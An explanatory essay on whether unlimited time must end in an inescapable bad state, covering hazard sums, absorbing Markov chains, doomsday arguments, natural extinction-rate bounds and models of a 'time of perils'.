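# The long-run fate of agents and civilisations: how to judge whether unlimited time must end badly

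## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Philosophers, physicists and mathematicians have long written about what becomes of a civilisation, or of a single mind, over very long stretches of time. For most of history the subject belonged to theology, and the major religions all have teachings about the end of the world. A smaller secular literature now approaches it through probability, cosmology and the study of technology. One argument in that literature comes in many versions, and its core is that anything which goes on for ever must sooner or later fall into a condition it cannot get out of. Stripped down, it has three premises:

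1. Every period carries some chance of entering a state with no exit.
2. That chance does not shrink fast enough as the periods go by.
3. Time has no end.

The conclusion is that the state arrives with probability one.

The logic is sound once the terms are defined exactly, so the dispute is over the premises and over whether the state is bad, a word that appears in none of them. People who use the argument tend to have extinction in mind, which seems too obviously bad to need the label, but the same reasoning applies to a pleasant condition that nobody can leave.

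### Four terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A person is an agent, and so is a civilisation if we treat it as a single actor. This is a simplification, because a civilisation's people can survive the collapse of its institutions.

An *absorbing state* is a condition that an agent can enter but never leave. Extinction is the standard example. The chance of leaving must be exactly zero, so a dictatorship with a one-in-a-million chance of falling each century is not absorbing.

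The *hazard* is the chance of entering an absorbing bad state in the next period, given survival so far. If the hazard is 1% in every century, an agent that survives to the start of the hundredth century has a 1% chance of entering the bad state during it. Seen from today, the chance that this happens in exactly the hundredth century is only about 0.37%, because the agent will probably have entered the bad state before then.

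An event that happens *with probability one* has a probability of 1, though it may still be logically possible for it not to happen. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, it will show heads at some point with probability one. An endless run of tails is logically possible, but its probability is zero. The term doesn't specify when the event will happen, and the wait could be longer than the present age of the universe.

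### The same risk, century after century

The simplest version of the argument keeps the hazard constant. If it is *h* in every period, the chance of surviving *n* periods is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, since the agent has to get through each period in turn. Here is what that gives for a hazard of 1% a century, next to one ten thousand times smaller:

| Time from now | Survival at 1% a century | Survival at one in a million a century |
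| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 years | about 90% | 99.999% |
| 10,000 years | 37% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 years | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| 100 million years | practically nil | 37% |

The average lifetime is 1/*h* periods, so the safer civilisation lasts 100 million years on average and the other lasts 10,000. Both still have zero chance of surviving for ever.

The 1% is an illustration, and published guesses are higher. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) cites John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. Spread evenly, that is about 7% a century. It also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom allows that publication bias may affect such figures, because scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. These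 guesses also cover only the next few centuries, while the conclusion depends on the hazard staying constant for ever.

The formula also applies to single minds. Bostrom remarks that if people's risk of dying stayed permanently at its age-20 level, they could expect to live roughly a thousand years. That corresponds to a hazard of roughly 0.1% a year. On these numbers, curing ageing would greatly delay death but not prevent it, since a person would have a 37% chance of living another thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of living another ten thousand.

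### The theorem behind the argument

Real agents grow, fight, recover and forget, and they are in more danger in some of these conditions than in others. Such changes are usually modelled with a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* uses R. A. Howard's picture of a frog jumping between lily pads, where the odds of the next jump depend on the pad the frog is on, not on the earlier ones.

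If a Markov chain has finitely many states and can get from every state to some absorbing state, perhaps in several steps, then it ends up in an absorbing state with probability one. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the proof.

The chapter's example is a drunk man on a four-block stretch of Park Avenue. His home is at corner 0 and a bar is at corner 4, and he stays for good at whichever he reaches first. At corners 1, 2 and 3 he walks left or right with equal probability. From any of these three corners, he has at least an even chance of reaching home or the bar within two steps. So the chance that he is still walking is at most 1/2 after two steps, 1/4 after four, and less than 1 in 1,000 after twenty. The general proof extends this argument to more states. Let *m* be a number of steps large enough to make escape possible from every state, and let *p* be the largest chance, over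 all starting states, of not escaping within *m* steps. The chance of not having escaped is then at most *p*² after 2*m* steps, *p*³ after 3*m*, and so on, and these powers fall to zero because *p* is below 1.

The theorem needs a weaker assumption than the three-premise argument makes. Absorption is certain as long as there is always a route to an exit, even if some periods carry no risk. At corner 2, for example, the man can't stop at the next step because both exits are two blocks away, but he is still certain to stop eventually. Similarly, a civilisation could have whole millennia of perfect safety and still be certain to end, if it could always drift back into a dangerous century and the odds never changed.

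But the theorem does not determine *which* absorbing state the system reaches. From corner 1 the man ends up at home with probability 3/4 and in the bar with probability 1/4; from the middle the odds are even. Something similar could be true of a civilisation. If each century brought a 1% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of reaching perfect and lasting safety, one of the two would be certain to happen eventually, and it would be safety with probability 3/4. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a recent forum essay, emphasises that extinction is an absorbing state. A reader replied that a highly competent "singleton" (one power strong enough to put down any rival) would be "somewhat of an absorbing state" as well.

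The safe condition is absorbing only if it is completely safe. If a civilisation in it still faces a constant one-in-a-billion chance of extinction per century, extinction becomes the only absorbing state, and its probability rises from 25% to 100%. "Certain doom" is then formally correct, but a civilisation that reaches safety would last another hundred billion years on average, which most people would gladly accept. A claim of certain doom is therefore hard to judge without an expected date.

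The theorem assumes fixed probabilities and finitely many states, and both assumptions are doubtful for a civilisation. Civilisations learn, so the odds can change from one century to the next. One can try to keep the probabilities fixed by including knowledge in the state, so that "has survived three pandemics and drawn the lessons" is a different state from "has survived none". But if knowledge can grow without limit, the number of states becomes infinite and the proof no longer works. The chance of avoiding absorption can rise towards 1 as the civilisation learns, so there may be no largest *p* below 1. Absorption may still be certain, but this no longer follows from the theorem, and someone has to show that the hazard doesn't fall fast enough to prevent it.

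### Permanent is one thing, bad is another

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. It helps to ask whether each one lasts and whether it is bad, because the two answers do not always match, though he did not design the families as states in a Markov chain.

Extinction is permanent, so the probability that it has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves further out. Whether it is bad depends on how it comes about, and Bostrom distinguishes two ways. Humanity may die out and leave nothing in its place, or it may turn into one or more new forms of life so different that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. If those successors carried on and expanded what people valued in the old humanity, he would not call the end of the species a disaster. An argument that "humanity" cannot last for ever may therefore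 be correct but apply only to this second case.

Recurrent collapse is bad but probably temporary. A *collapse* is a large, lasting loss of a civilisation's organisation and technology, and recovery may follow it. Every historical collapse was local, and other societies carried on. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible global collapse that humanity would survive but never recover from. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a finely balanced cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. He also applies the reasoning of the three-premise argument to this forecast. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or of breaking through to a higher level, the pattern ends with probability one, unless that chance falls towards zero quickly enough. The same reasoning counts against the permanence of any condition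 that can end, whether good or bad.

A plateau means that technology levels off and stays within a narrow band. Bostrom thinks a permanent one is unlikely, partly because a decision to stop development would have to hold everywhere and survive for tens of thousands of years. He still thinks a plateau is more likely to last than a cycle of collapse, because it is compatible with complete *stasis*, in which civilisation continues without further significant change. His example is a very stable political system that relies on surveillance and population control and favours the status quo. His definition of existential disaster includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development, so a comfortable society that had closed off nearly everything better could qualify. Someone who judges a society by how well its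 members live might not call it a disaster, and a theorem about absorbing states can't settle that disagreement.

Posthumanity, the last family, is a radical change in the human condition through technology or economic growth. A population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years would be enough. The probability that posthumanity has occurred at some point rises over time, as does that of extinction. But a posthuman civilisation may fall back to a human level, so the change is not necessarily permanent, unlike extinction. It is also not good by definition, and Bostrom warns against assuming that greater technological capability makes things go better.

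His earlier paper *Existential Risks* distinguishes permanence from badness most sharply. It separates terminal risks from "endurable" ones, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from either, so the three-premise argument is not about them. People also make the opposite mistake of treating extinction as the only permanent loss. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes in which humans survive.

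### Questions to put to any such argument

The thing that has to last might be a person, a biological species, a set of institutions, or anything that carries on what its predecessors cared about. The more narrowly we define it, the easier it is to prove that it will end, but the less the proof may matter.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three kinds of failure that writers on AI risk often conflate: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation but may remain alive and prosperous. Each needs its own evidence. A claim of severe disruption, even worldwide, is weaker than a claim of any of the three.

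Anyone who argues that unlimited time must end badly has to show that the failure is permanent. Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to reverse it. For a tyranny or a ruined economy, the person making the argument must explain why every route to recovery stays closed, and for how long. A very small chance of recovery, if it holds steady, adds up over unlimited time just as a very small chance of disaster does.

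Whether a civilisation could last for ever depends on how the hazard changes over all future time. Knowing that it is above zero today, or that it will never reach zero, tells us little. Bostrom mentions one possible path, in which the next few centuries are a critical phase and a civilisation that gets through them has an extremely high life expectancy. Whether that civilisation could then last for ever depends on how quickly the remaining hazard falls.

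*Is time unlimited?* At every finite date in the table above, the chance of survival is greater than zero, and an ending becomes certain only in the limit of infinite time. If there is a last century, a civilisation with a constant hazard has some chance of reaching it intact, so the conclusion "with probability one" fails. If the last century comes because of heat death, the running-down of all usable energy, the civilisation would still end, but that conclusion would need a separate argument from physics.

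## Adding up the risk over all future time

When the hazard changes from one period to the next, the chance of survival is still a product. An agent with hazards *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on gets through the first *n* periods with probability

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *hₙ*)

and its chance of lasting for ever is the limit of this product as *n* grows. No factor is above 1, so the product never rises. It either shrinks to zero or levels off somewhere above it.

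Whether an agent can last for ever depends on the sum of its hazards over all future periods. If the sum is finite and no single hazard equals 1, the agent has a positive chance of lasting for ever. If the sum is infinite, the agent will end with probability 1. Hazards with a finite sum are called *summable*.

For any hazard *h*, 1 − *h* is at most e^(−*h*), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the bound falls to zero, and so does the product. If the sum is finite, there is a date after which the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. For an agent that reaches that date, the chance of ending in any particular later period is no more than that period's hazard, so the chance of ever ending is below 1/2. Such an agent is therefore more likely than not to last for ever. The chance of reaching the date is also above zero, because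 finitely many factors above zero can't multiply to zero.

### Three hazards that keep falling

Each hazard in this table falls for ever and never reaches zero.

| Hazard in period *t* | Sum over all periods | Survival through 10 periods | Through 1,000 periods | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | infinite | 9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | about 0.64 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1%, halving every period | about 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

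With a hazard of 1/(*t* + 1), the agent faces a risk of 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. Its chance of survival is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving 1/(*t* + 1) after *t* periods, which shrinks towards zero, so the agent is certain to die eventually. But its expected lifetime is infinite, because that is the sum of the chances of surviving at least one period, at least two, and so on, and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite total. Half of all such agents die in the first period, but a few extremely long lives pull the average up without limit, so the median is a better guide to when an agent will die.

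If the hazard in period *t* is squared, from 1/(*t* + 1) to 1/(*t* + 1)², the chance of survival no longer falls to zero. The terms cancel again, and the chance of surviving *t* periods is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)). This is 3/4 after one period, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three, and it approaches 1/2. Most of the danger comes early, so an agent that has survived ten periods has an 11/12 chance of lasting forever.

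If the hazard starts at 1% a century and halves every century, the sum is only 2% and about 98% of such civilisations never end. That is very fast improvement, but even if the hazard took a hundred centuries to halve, about 23% would never end. Any fixed halving time gives a finite sum, provided that the halving never stops. If the hazard stops falling at one in a billion per century, the sum is infinite. Backup copies are one way to keep a hazard falling. According to *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, a number of independent copies that grows only with the logarithm of time is enough for a non-zero chance of surviving for ever.

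### When the hazard depends on history

So far we have assumed that each period has one hazard, known in advance. A real civilisation's hazard in its five-hundredth century would depend on which wars it had fought and what it had learnt from them, so each possible history has its own sequence of hazards and its own sum.

The tool for this case is a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli stated early in the twentieth century. In the lemma's basic form, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many happen.

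Paul Lévy's conditional version doesn't require the events to be independent. At each step it uses the probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far. With probability one, infinitely many of the events happen if and only if these conditional probabilities add up to infinity.

An agent can enter an absorbing state only once, so the probability that it survives for ever while its hazards add up to infinity is zero. An agent has some chance of surviving for ever if it has some chance of reaching a point after which its remaining hazards are sure to add up to less than 1.

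For example, a civilisation might start with a 1% chance of destruction each century. Each century also brings a 1% chance of a scare that it survives and that leads it to make reforms, halving its chance of destruction per century from then on. Scares come about once every hundred centuries, so its expected total risk, summed over all centuries, is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. Its chance of lasting for ever is about 21%.

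If each reform also halves the chance of further scares, the next event at every stage is equally likely to be a scare or the end. Lasting for ever would take an unbroken run of scares, which has probability zero, like an endless run of heads from a fair coin. The hazard for any surviving civilisation still falls towards zero, but each halving now doubles the time until the next event, so every stage adds as much risk as the one before.

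### "Whatever is possible will happen"

Infinite time does not guarantee that everything possible will happen, though many people assume it does. The decimal 0.101001000100001…, which gains an extra zero before each new 1, never ends or settles into a repeating pattern, yet it contains no 9, although any place could have held one. Someone who picked each digit at random from the ten would write a 9 with probability one, because the chance is a tenth at every place and infinitely many tenths have an infinite sum. If the chance of a 9 at place *t* were instead 1/(*t* + 1)², the chances would have a finite sum, and the probability of never writing a 9 would be one half.

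A LessWrong discussion, *Argument from infinity*, comes close to stating the right condition. One commenter held that a terrible scenario will happen "almost surely" (with probability one) unless its yearly probability is constantly decreasing. Another disagreed, saying that the probability need only drop to zero at some point, and asked about the current chance of Nikita Khrushchev ordering a nuclear strike on the United States. The first commenter answered that this chance dropped sharply in 1971, when Khrushchev died, and is still shrinking because "it is becoming more difficult to resurrect him". On this view, the chance is not zero but may keep falling for ever, so the strike may never happen.

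A hazard that falls for ever can still make the end certain, as 1/(*t* + 1) does, because its sum is infinite. A hazard that sometimes jumps up can still have a finite sum. The commenters also disagree about whether any real probability is ever exactly zero, but the test doesn't depend on the answer.

A version of the shortcut can be defended for infinite space. Diodorus Cronus, an ancient Greek philosopher, is said to have claimed that everything possible either is happening or will happen. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, defend a similar claim on physical grounds. They argue from the theory of cosmic inflation that the universe contains infinitely many regions of any given size, and from quantum mechanics that only finitely many histories can unfold in a region in a finite time. The regions develop independently, and each possible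 history has the same fixed chance in each comparable region, so the sum of these chances over all regions is infinite and every possible history happens somewhere with probability one. They point out that although everything that can happen to you happens to some exact duplicate of you, it may not happen to you. On their account, some copy of our civilisation is destroyed next century and another lasts for millions of years, and ours could be either.

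### Not knowing the hazard

Nobody knows the hazard for the coming century, let alone for all the later ones. Suppose someone is 90% confident that it will stay at 1% a century for ever, and 10% confident that it will stay at 1% for ten centuries and then drop to zero. The probability of surviving for ever is zero if the hazard is constant, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if it is temporary. The overall probability is therefore 10% of 90%, or about 9%.

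The calculation should average the chance of survival, not the hazard. From the eleventh century on, the average hazard is 0.9% per century, and treating that as a constant would wrongly imply that the end is certain. It would put the chance of surviving a thousand centuries at about 0.01%, whereas the correct figure is about 9%.

Survivors should also revise their estimate of the risk as time passes. The first ten centuries are equally dangerous on both hypotheses, so surviving them is not evidence for either. After that, each century survived is evidence that the danger has gone. The credence in safety rises from 10% to about 23% by century 110 and 94% by century 510. Over those 500 centuries, the estimated hazard for the next century falls from 0.9% to about 0.06%. The estimate falls even though no civilisation has become safer since its tenth century, because the ones in permanent danger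 die out and a growing share of those left were already safe. A civilisation with a long record of survival can therefore look as if it is learning to manage its risks when it was only lucky that its danger ended after the tenth century.

Estimates of long-run survival depend heavily on the weight given to hazards with a finite sum. Suppose someone is sure that the hazard is constant and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of surviving *t* periods is exactly 1/(*t* + 1). As in the first row of the table, the end is certain and the expected lifetime is infinite, even though very small constant hazards get some weight. To get a positive chance of lasting for ever, one has to give nonzero credence to the danger ending or falling fast enough for its sum to be finite.

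### The universal doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is an attempt to lower that credence using a single fact, how early in human history we were born. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, introduces it with an urn that is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million. If you draw number 7, that result is 100,000 times more likely with ten balls than with a million, so you should be 99.999% sure that the urn holds ten. The argument then replaces the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. About 70 billion have been born so far. If the final total will be either 100 billion or 10 million billion, and the two looked equally likely beforehand, the same arithmetic makes it almost certain that humanity will die out within a few centuries.

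This version treats ours as the only civilisation. If there are many, each has the same number of early people, whatever size it eventually reaches, so being early doesn't help you tell which kind of civilisation you are in, though it is evidence about how common each kind is. If many civilisations grew enormous, nearly everyone would live late in an enormous one, and we do not. Knobe and his co-authors concluded that almost all civilisations are probably short-lived, including ours, and called this "universal doomsday".

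Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, worked out how strong the effect is. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that survive their early threats and grow large, and let a large civilisation contain *R* times as many people as a small one. Take the population of a small civilisation as one unit. The average civilisation then contains 1 + *f*(*R* − 1) units of people, of which one unit is early. So a randomly chosen person is early with probability

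1/(1 + *f*(*R* − 1)).

With *R* at a million, this probability is about 1 in 500,000 if half of all civilisations grow large, and about 1 in 2 if only one in a million does. Gerig and colleagues first treat every value of *f* as equally likely, which gives our civilisation an even chance of growing large. They then reweight each value by this probability, which lowers the chance to 1/ln *R* − 1/(*R* − 1), or about 7%. The single-civilisation argument, starting from the same even chance, would lower it to about one in a million. Because logarithms grow so slowly, Gerig and colleagues' figure would still be about 0.4% even if *R* were 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

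The 7% is for a single threat. If a civilisation must survive several independent threats, and the fraction surviving each is equally unknown, the formula gives 1% for two threats and 0.2% for three. The paper's summary figure of "a few percent" therefore applies to a civilisation facing fewer threats than most people would list.

A bigger weakness is that the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Gerig and colleagues also try two models in which half of all civilisations survive each threat and the number of threats is unknown. The probability of facing many threats drops off very steeply in one (a Gaussian curve) and more gently in the other (an exponential curve). In both, the expected number of threats is about three and the prior survival chance is about 40% (the paper prints 80%, but its formulas give half that). Taking our early birth into account lowers that chance to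 about 2% in the Gaussian model and, with *R* at a billion, to about four in a million in the exponential one. The update can multiply the weight of a bleak hypothesis by up to *R*, so the answer depends on the prior probability someone gave to a universe with a great many threats, and nobody has data on that.

There is also a dispute about whether to update this way at all. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you are more likely to exist in a universe with more people in it. This raises the probability of a large civilisation, which exactly cancels the reduction from finding yourself early. Gerig and colleagues set the assumption aside for their calculation and report that they disagree among themselves about it.

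The usual objection to self-indication is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and the philosopher tells them they don't need an experiment because the more populous theory is already a trillion times likelier. Gerig accepts the reasoning behind self-indication but thinks it has a limit. If the universe is so large that every possible person almost certainly exists somewhere, adding more people can't make your existence any likelier. Self-indication then no longer cancels the prediction of doom. He acknowledges that his argument fails if the people who exist are always a tiny share of those who could exist. His calculation also compares only two extremes, a universe where every civilisation stays small and one where every civilisation grows large, and that choice brings back the full factor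 of *R*.

The disagreement is about what our evidence is. The statistician Radford Neal takes our evidence to be that someone with these memories exists somewhere. Early people exist whether or not their civilisation later grows large, so on his view being early is no evidence about the future. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, add that this particular person turned out to be the one doing the reasoning, out of everyone who might have been. This addition restores the doomsday penalty and, when applied to many civilisations, gives the same fraction of early people that Gerig and colleagues use.

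Critics object that the last human alive could use the same rule in reverse and infer that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept this inference but reply that any statistical method misleads someone with very unusual data, and that a real last survivor would know far more about the past than we know about the future. They also answer the complaint that the result depends on whom we count. A doomsday calculation for the genus *Homo* has the same form as one for *Homo sapiens*, but it uses a larger birth rank and so predicts a longer future.

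Others find the conclusion itself hard to believe. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum (2004) notes that our position would be typical only if fewer than about one civilisation in a billion grew large. War, natural disasters and decisions not to expand could each stop some civilisations from growing, but he finds it hard to imagine that they stop nearly all of them, and the doomsday argument provides no mechanism that would. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) similarly objects that doomsday reasoning counts so heavily against any long future that it would nearly end the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

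Those who accept the universal argument should assign a higher probability to dangers that all civilisations share, but not to local ones. Knobe and his co-authors say, for example, that we should worry more that solar systems like ours contain many undetected asteroids, but no more that a particular asteroid is heading for Earth.

The calculation breaks down for a civilisation that never ends. If people go on being born in it for ever, *R* is infinite and 1/ln *R* is zero, so its chance would be zero however quickly its hazard fell. Gerig and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the average civilisation has a finite population, which means that the share of such everlasting civilisations must be zero.

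## Judging whether a civilisation's risk can keep falling

Whether a real civilisation's hazards have a finite sum depends on how much danger it faces now and how that danger changes over time. The best evidence about the current level concerns extinction from natural causes, including asteroids, volcanoes, disease and any that nobody has identified yet. *Homo sapiens* has survived these for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to put an upper limit on the natural rate.

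If a species has a constant extinction rate of μ a year, its chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). A species would have a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate for humans is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If we count from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

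Only a species that lasts long enough to invent science can do this calculation, so our long record might be luck. One test of this adds a step between the first humans and the first scientific observers. If that step has the same small chance of happening every year, the limits move by less than a factor of two, even if the expected wait is billions of years. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reach science do so quickly and have a short past, so our long past is still evidence against that level of danger.

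Humanity's survival record is worthless as evidence about extinction risk only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer has a long past however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (the paper prints 200 million), and they see no reason why an equally unlikely event couldn't have produced scientists early. They also point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

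Evidence from other species leads to similar estimates. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Large volcanic eruptions are a harder case, because one estimate is that they happen every 17,000 years. But communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

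These limits apply to the average rate over the whole record, so they don't show whether the natural hazard has been rising or falling. They also don't guarantee survival for ever, since even a constant hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year adds up to infinity over unlimited time.

### Dangers without a track record

The natural limits cover only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the same 10% standard, that record rules out only annual risks above about 1 in 35. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that historical frequencies can't help because humans have never gone extinct. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain.

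Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still think that human-made risk is larger than natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. They assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, though nobody can check this. On those figures, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk.

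Modellers therefore have to assume much of the answer. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three kinds of model to estimate how likely our civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. In the first, danger is high now and drops later. In the second, several competing risks could end a civilisation as it moves between conditions. In the third, the hazard depends on how technology and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez used the limit from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to constrain natural risk, and adjusted the models to fit forecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100. The median answers still ranged from about 1% to 49%, almost entirely because of the choice of model, so a single figure for the next millennium mostly reflects how the hazard is assumed to change over time.

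### What a constant risk implies

One way to see how much the shape matters is to ask what it is worth to make the present century safer. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he calls the Simple Model. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing has value afterwards. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

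*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Each term is 1 − *r* times the one before, so the series adds up to its first term, 1 − *r*, divided by *r*. The future is therefore worth four centuries at a risk of 20% a century, and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as they were. Those who survive this century collect *v* and then face a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, so survival is worth *v*/*r* in total. The chance of survival has gone up by *fr*. The gain is

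*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the future being protected in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one extra century.

In a simulation in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, halving all human-made risk for 100 years adds between 35 and 49 expected years of human survival across the range of risks that experts have guessed, close to the 50 that *fv* would give. The gain is smaller when the risk is higher, because people may not live to benefit from the later years of the effort. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly argues that a chance of extinction works like a discount rate on the future, so acknowledging the risk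 weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

Thorstad argues that what he calls existential risk pessimism, the belief that risk is very high this century, undermines the case for reducing risk. Cutting the risk by one percentage point for a single century is worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20% a century, but 0.5*v* if it is 2%. Even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century for ever gains only five-ninths of *v*, because a civilisation facing an 18% risk each century is still likely to end soon.

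### Existential security and the time of perils

People who think the risk is high now usually don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves, and that the prudent or lucky ones pass safely through a "time of perils". Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but he hopes humanity will reach *existential security*, a condition in which total existential risk over all future time is low.

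Existential security requires more than a finite sum of hazards. If the hazard is 20% this century and halves every century after that, the hazards add up to only 40%, but the civilisation still has about a 35% chance of ending at some point.

To put the time of perils into the model, suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level *s* for good. A civilisation that reaches the safe period has a future worth *V* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

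*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than *v*. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be much larger. With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 160*v*. (Thorstad's text gives that figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give it for 0.01%.) The gain shrinks to 3*v* if the danger lasts twenty centuries and to 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. If the danger lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%, the gain is only 1.6*v*.

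The same method also works for comparing other risk paths, including when later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. This table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10%. Value that grows with the cube of time would suit a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed.

| Risk per century | Every century worth *v* | Century *t* worth *tv* | Century *t* worth *t*³*v* |
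| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% for ever | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | about 60*v* |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 160*v* | 1.6 million *v* | about 10¹⁵*v* |
| The same, but with two more centuries at 20% after the first 1,000 safe ones | 108*v* | 1.0 million *v* | about 6 × 10¹⁴*v* |
| 20%, halving every century | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Every gain is finite as long as the risk settles above zero, because the chance of survival then shrinks by a fixed proportion each century. That eventually outweighs any growth in value that follows a power of time. In the last row the hazards have a finite sum, so the civilisation may last for ever and the value is unlimited. The difference between a gain of a tenth of a century and an unlimited one comes entirely from assumptions about the distant future.

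A second time of perils reduces the gain by about a third, which is small compared with the other differences in the table. But if such periods keep coming, the end is certain however far apart they are, because each one kills 36% of the civilisations that reach it.

### Reasons to expect a drop

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has made people more destructive. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning seems to imply more danger, and pessimists need to explain why it doesn't.

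One explanation for why risk might fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which may acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad asks how this would cut the risk by the required factor of 2,000, from 20% to 0.01%. He notes that some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a perfectly united world would care about at most twenty times as many people as those governments do now. This comparison assumes that risk falls in proportion to the number of people governments care about, which may be too pessimistic, because a united world could do things that no single country can, such as enforcing a ban everywhere.

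Thorstad thinks the best argument for a drop in risk is a growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In it, workers produce either consumer goods or safety. The hazard rises with consumption *C* and falls with safety *H*, in proportion to *C*^ε/*H*^β, where the exponents set how strongly each affects it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves labour and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the hazard rises at first and then falls exponentially towards zero. The total hazard over all time is then finite, so a civilisation in this model has a nonzero chance of lasting for ever.

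In the simplest case both exponents are 1. If consumption then grows by 2% a year and safety by 3%, the hazard falls by about 1% a year. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 10% over all future time, so the civilisation has roughly a 90% chance of never ending. If both grow by 2%, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and the civilisation is certain to end eventually. In this case, a society that grows richer but always spends the same share of its income on safety doesn't become safer, because the danger grows as quickly as the safety.

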